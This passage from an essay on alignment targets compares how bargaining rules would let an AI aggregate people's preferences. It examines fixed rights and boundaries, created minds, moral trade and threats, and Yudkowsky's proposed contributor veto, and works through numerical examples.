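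Kosoy's procedure works in much the same way. In the first round, Alice's modified utility depends only on whether she reads the book, and Bob's only on whether he does, so Bob reads it. By their real utilities, this is worth 0 to Alice and 1 to Bob. In the second round, they can both gain 1 if Alice reads it instead, and Nash's rule selects that agreement. Alice therefore reads a book she dislikes instead of Bob, who wanted to read it.

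This is harmless enough with a book, but the same procedure also permits trades in suffering. In the earlier example, nine heretics and one fanatic could share twenty new cakes. When the fanatic valued a unit of torture as much as five cakes, Nash's rule gave each heretic about 2.2 cakes and 0.6 units of torture. If there are two rounds and the modified utilities also apply to the starting point, the first round gives everyone two cakes and no torture. In the second, each heretic accepts about 0.1 units of torture in return for another 0.2 cakes. The procedure cuts the torture by more than four fifths, but it still lets heretics accept the rest in exchange for cake.

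Designers could make the right not to be tortured inalienable, so that nobody could trade it away. Sen's theorem shows that the AI would then sometimes have to refuse an agreement that everyone prefers. A designer who distrusts such agreements may still think the rule worthwhile, especially if people could come under pressure to give up the right or could later regret doing so.

### Boundaries and fixed rights

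Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has argued that utility theory lacks a concept of boundaries, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a country's border. An AI could treat what lies inside a person's boundary as that person's own business. This would protect Dave's knuckles and the private lives that a disgusted majority wants to control.

But if a private utopia lies within its owner's boundary, the boundary also protects any simulation of an enemy that the owner runs there. Another difficulty, which Cederborg raises in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, is that a clever AI that wants to hurt Steve can look for ways around any constraint and can target whatever he cares about. A boundary around Steve's body does not stop the AI from hurting him by harming the friends or the city he loves. Cederborg would therefore rather influence what the AI wants for Steve than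 limit what it may do to him.

Fixed rights could protect more than a boundary does. The simplest would forbid any outcome that someone rates as worse than death. In the hundred-person case this removes Hell, which greatly changes the results under some rules. With Hell included, when the AI added up utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the ordinary people lost everything once R passed 197. Without Hell, Plenty scores 99 and Concession scores 1, whatever R is.

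This right has much less effect when failure to agree means extinction. The table shows the results under Nash's rule for the person hated by a million others and for a fanatic who rates extinction at 0.4. It assumes that the fanatic's payoffs depend only on what other people experience.

| Repair | Share of a good life that the hated person keeps | Share conceded to the fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 80.2% |
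| Ban on outcomes worse than death | 10% | 80.2% |
| Cederborg's rule | 100% | 0% |
| Kosoy's two rounds | 100% | 0% |

The ban has no effect in either case, because the haters leave their victim slightly better off than dead, and the fanatic's power comes from being willing to let everyone die. The ban would also have to cover only what happens to the person themselves. Otherwise, the fanatic could call Plenty worse than death and demand that the AI forbid it.

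The two repairs that work avoid the earlier conflict between protecting every lone victim and refusing every lone fanatic, because they depend on whose life each preference concerns as well as on payoffs.

The bargain cannot settle that question. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that expected utility theory does not address which preferences are morally acceptable. Harsanyi mentions an earlier attempt by the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought we need to respect only legitimate interests but gave no clear criterion for them. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward, but he did not offer one.

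Dworkin's defence of rights suggests that designers might begin with a list of protected freedoms. As Chang explains, Dworkin saw rights as a practical answer to a weakness of democracy, which is that votes do not show whether people want something for themselves or want to control others. Societies can protect free expression and sexual choice in advance because majorities are likely to restrict these freedoms out of a desire to control others. An AI would need such a list as much as a parliament does, unless it could reliably separate the two kinds of preference.

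People could also choose the rights together, but they would need a rule for choosing. If the AI counted all their preferences, a fanatic could demand something in return for agreeing to protect heretics, and 51% could vote to leave the other 49% unprotected. If it ignored preferences about other people, the designers would already have decided the main question.

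## People and minds with no seat in the negotiation

A floor protects only the people whose payoffs the AI counts. Kosoy would count only the people alive when the AI starts. The owner of a private utopia could not simulate an existing person without that person's consent, but the AI could fill the utopia with new people. Kosoy granted that some owners would create low-status people to dominate and that this could be bad, but she still preferred it to extinction.

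In the hundred-person case, suppose the fanatic would be just as happy with 99 newly created victims, who would have no disagreement payoff or veto. The AI could then give the ordinary people Plenty and the fanatic a private Hell. If the ordinary people don't care about the victims, every party gets the maximum payoff of 1, and all three bargaining rules choose this outcome.

Kosoy answers that the parties can bargain on behalf of such people. If someone wants created minds to live well, that wish is part of their utility function, so the AI will take it into account. The amount of protection depends on how many parties care, how strongly they care, and what the others would gain from the harm.

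### The "selfish bastards" case

On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes a hypothetical he calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Even after the best possible extrapolation, 90% of humanity would endorse a world in which they have rights themselves but may create artificial people and hurt them. They would enjoy this so much that the other 10% could not stop them, even in a parliament that gives weight to strong feelings.

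Suppose the AI's sponsors belong to the 10%. Yudkowsky argues that their usual reasons for sharing control then lose their force. Being fair to the 90% means being unfair to the people they would hurt. The project can't lose the support of the 90%, because they never gave it any. And the sponsors can't defer to the combined volition as wiser than their own, because by their own considered values it is worse. He suggests a check in three stages:

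1. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition. It then extrapolates the volition of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, and asks only whether they would accept the first result.
2. If they would not, the AI starts again with all living humans but leaves out any part of their extrapolated wills that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors' volition gets another yes-or-no vote.
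3. If the answer is still no, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

Two further rules are meant to stop the contributors from using their veto to bargain. The AI extrapolates everyone as though they had no worries about the check, so nobody softens their demands to get past it. The contributors must ignore whether the fallback would suit them better and judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

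Even so, the bargain is unequal, because a rich funder might have a large say in the check while most of humanity would have none. Yudkowsky defends the second stage by arguing that people who would disregard everyone else if they had the power cannot complain when others disregard them. He defends the third by saying that fairness does not oblige the contributors to run something they would regret having built. These are reasonable arguments for a veto, but they rest on the contributors' power over the project, which an impartial arbitrator would ignore.

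The filter in the second stage may also fail to remove the people it is meant to remove. Someone might give every living human a fair share of the future and still regard created minds as property. Whether the filter removes that person depends on whether created minds count as "others", which is the question in dispute. The check also assumes that the contributors are kinder than the majority. If they would enjoy owning such servants too, they will approve the first result.

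### Buying restraint

Most people may care little about created minds but also gain little from hurting them. If so, a determined minority could offer them something in return for stopping. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) describes such deals as exchanges of commitments between people with different beliefs, such as vegetarians and evangelists. In an example about wild animals from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, animal welfarists and deep ecologists can each expect a value of 50 if they fight for control. If they agree to reduce the animals' suffering by the methods that least offend the ecologists, each side gets 60 for certain.

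Suppose a hundred people each own a private world worth 1 to them. Ninety of them would like to keep created minds as servants who suffer, which would be worth an extra 0.01 to each owner. The other ten are protectors, and each loses 0.005 for every world that contains such servants, or 0.45 if all ninety keep them.

Giving up the servants would lose the ninety owners 0.9 in total and gain the protectors 4.5. If people can trade parts of their worlds, and everyone values these parts equally, many deals would benefit both sides. Starting from current ownership, Nash's rule gives each of the hundred people the same gain of 0.036. To reach it, each protector gives up 0.414 and each owner receives 0.046. Nobody keeps suffering servants, but the protectors give up about two fifths of what they have, although 0.09 each would have covered the owners' losses.

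The result is different if failure to agree means extinction, which everyone rates at 0. Nobody then owns a world before the agreement, so the owners have nothing to trade. Nash's rule prevents the suffering and gives everyone a whole world, and the protectors give up nothing. Kosoy's two-stage procedure gives the same result if the AI treats the servants' suffering as part of *y*, which covers everything that people care about but cannot observe. Her operator then leaves the protectors' concern in place. The protectors therefore have to give something up only if the majority starts with a right to do the harm.

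### When protection by trade fails

If each owner valued the servants' suffering at more than 0.05, no trade could stop it, because the ten protectors together lose only 0.05 for each world. Starting from extinction does not help in that case. In a numerical version of the "selfish bastards" case, the suffering is worth 0.2 to each owner. Nash's rule then allows it in all ninety worlds and gives each protector an extra 0.585 of a world in compensation. By their own values, the protectors end up better off than if nobody had kept servants, while the servants, who bear the harm, get nothing.

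The protectors also have to act together. Restraint in one world is worth 0.005 to a single protector, but the world's owner loses 0.01 by it, so no protector would trade for it alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons but would rather let others pay for. In its example, a million people each value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as something they all care about. If they all switched their spending to the shared good, each would be a thousand times better off by their own values, but each would do better still by continuing to spend on simulations while the others switched.

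Voluntary contracts do not easily solve this. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs will fail if a single person refuses. If it needs only 90% of the signatures, people may hold out in the hope that theirs will not be needed. *Moral public goods are a big deal* therefore favours governments that can tax people to fund what they vote for.

An AI that calculates the bargain doesn't need anyone to sign an agreement, but it rewards protectors who hide their concern. If one of the ten pretended not to care, Nash's rule would give that person 0.0315 instead of taking 0.414 from them, and they would still get the world they wanted. If eight of them did this, the remaining two could no longer gain from the deal. A group that shares a mild wish for excessive punishment can also pool contributions to bring it about in the same way.

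Owners could also hide harm. If half of them took the money and secretly kept their servants, each protector would have given up 0.414 for a benefit of 0.225. The AI could inspect every world, but private utopias are supposed to be as isolated as their owners wish. Inspection might not be enough either. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill point out that people could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy a servitude that is nonetheless bad. Past progress against discrimination owed much to victims who protested and went on strike, which the roughly 200 million chickens that people kill every day cannot do.

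Finally, people can profit by threatening harm that they do not enjoy. In the example, nearly all of an owner's 0.046 comes from the protectors' distress. An owner who got no pleasure from the suffering would still receive 0.045 if the rule assumed that the suffering would happen without a deal. If all the owners made their servants suffer enough to double the protectors' distress, each owner would receive 0.091. The threat becomes more tempting when such suffering takes fewer resources to produce.

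Moorhouse and MacAskill see the same danger in trade between value systems generally. In their example, Alice does not care about animals but threatens to mistreat a great many unless Bob, who does care about them, gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

They are otherwise hopeful about trade. If most people want a fairly ordinary utopia and a few want as much happiness as possible, the first group could have the Milky Way and the second could have all the other galaxies within reach. Each would get nearly everything it wanted. A minority could likewise trade for better treatment of digital minds if the majority had to give up little. Superintelligent AI might also make contracts that nobody could break.

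Bargaining works less well between groups that always want more resources and have different uses for them. Timing also matters, because people who are already very rich may be much harder to satisfy than people today. A majority could also ban things that only a minority values. And if suffering outweighs happiness, or takes fewer resources to produce, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit they have not studied threats in depth, and they are not sure everyone would accept a legal system that prevented threats. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, but the essay's arguments led him to raise this to between 5% and 10%.

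### Who should be a party

If created minds were parties to the negotiation themselves, they would not need to rely on other people's sympathy. Political theorists call the question of who may take part in which decision the boundary problem. The Institute for Futures Studies, which ran a project on it from 2016 to 2021, describes it as one of the most fundamental problems in democratic theory. People cannot settle it by a vote without first deciding who may vote.

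Kosoy gives two reasons for including only people alive at the launch. The AI can reliably identify existing people and learn their values, which it cannot do for people who might exist later. And a project needs support only from people who are already alive.

Arbital gives three arguments against including all mammals. First, humanity might be wrong about how much animals matter, and extrapolation would correct a mistake in people's views but could not undo a decision to give animals a permanent say. Second, extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as ruling over other suffering animals. Third, it is fair to ask people who care about animals to use some of their own influence to protect them, since the programmers have no special reason to favour those people's view.

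As the page acknowledges, the AI's builders could use the first two replies to exclude everyone else, on the grounds that if including other people is right, the builders' own extrapolated wishes will bring it about. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third reply, which appeals to a boundary that people could agree on without fighting over it. Animals neither support the project nor get angry at being left out.

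Arbital includes young children and uncontacted tribes, even though they can't protest to the programmers. It would be unkind to ignore them, their relatives might object, and they will live in the future that the AI shapes. Animals and created minds will live in that future too. Dead people won't, so leaving them to the goodwill of the living seems easier to justify.

A commenter on the page doubted that "everyone alive" is a natural boundary. Other people could propose including every creature whose wishes can be extrapolated, every human who has ever lived or future generations, and a rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the commenter argued, the obvious method is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal shares would greatly reduce the influence of many researchers, investors and regulators,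 who are well placed to obstruct the project. A boundary based on who could cause trouble is even worse for animals and created minds, because they can't cause any.

Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes to extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds that come to exist, arguing that the AI could help or harm them in ways that matter morally. To the worry about strange preferences, Moret replies that the AI would follow what these beings would want after reflection that made their wishes as coherent as possible, rather than what they want now. Such reflection is easier to imagine for a digital mind than for a chicken, which might have to become a very different creature before it could reflect.

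A seat would make a large difference to a farmed animal. Under a rule that nobody may end up worse off than dead, a hen whose life is worse than death could veto any future that continued it. But giving seats to new minds would encourage people to create allies. Suppose the lone fanatic in the hundred-person case creates a hundred minds with the same values. With extinction rated at 0, the conceded share under Nash's rule rises from 1% to 50.5%. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, identical allies add nothing, but new minds with different demands do. Limiting seats to minds that exist at the launch prevents both tricks, but it also excludes minds created later for other reasons.

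Future people raise a further problem because the agreement determines which of them will exist. Under Nash's rule, the choice of units doesn't matter as long as the same people appear in every product. But if one agreement creates an extra person, that person's gain becomes an extra factor in its product. Writing the gain as 0.5 would halve the product, while writing the same gain as 5 on another scale would multiply it by five. The designers' choice of units would then affect how many people should exist under the rule.

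The parties could instead admit future people to later rounds of bargaining. Another participant in the discussion with Kosoy imagined that 90% of people want this, while 10% agree only if they keep their own share of power. Kosoy would let the 10% keep their share forever in exchange for their support. The participant worried that repeating this over many rounds would leave little power to share. If a tenth of the remaining shared power went in each round to people who refused to share it further, 35% would still be shared after ten rounds and about 0.5% after fifty. The participant later decided the worry was probably misplaced, since people who foresaw this could choose a better arrangement in the first bargain.

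Designers could also protect minds without giving them a seat. They could forbid the AI to create anyone who would rank their own life as worse than not existing. This would rule out the fanatic's private Hell, and since the rule gives new minds no influence, nobody could gain by creating allies. The AI could always comply by creating nobody. But it would still need to know which minds can suffer, and the rule would allow servants designed to love their servitude.
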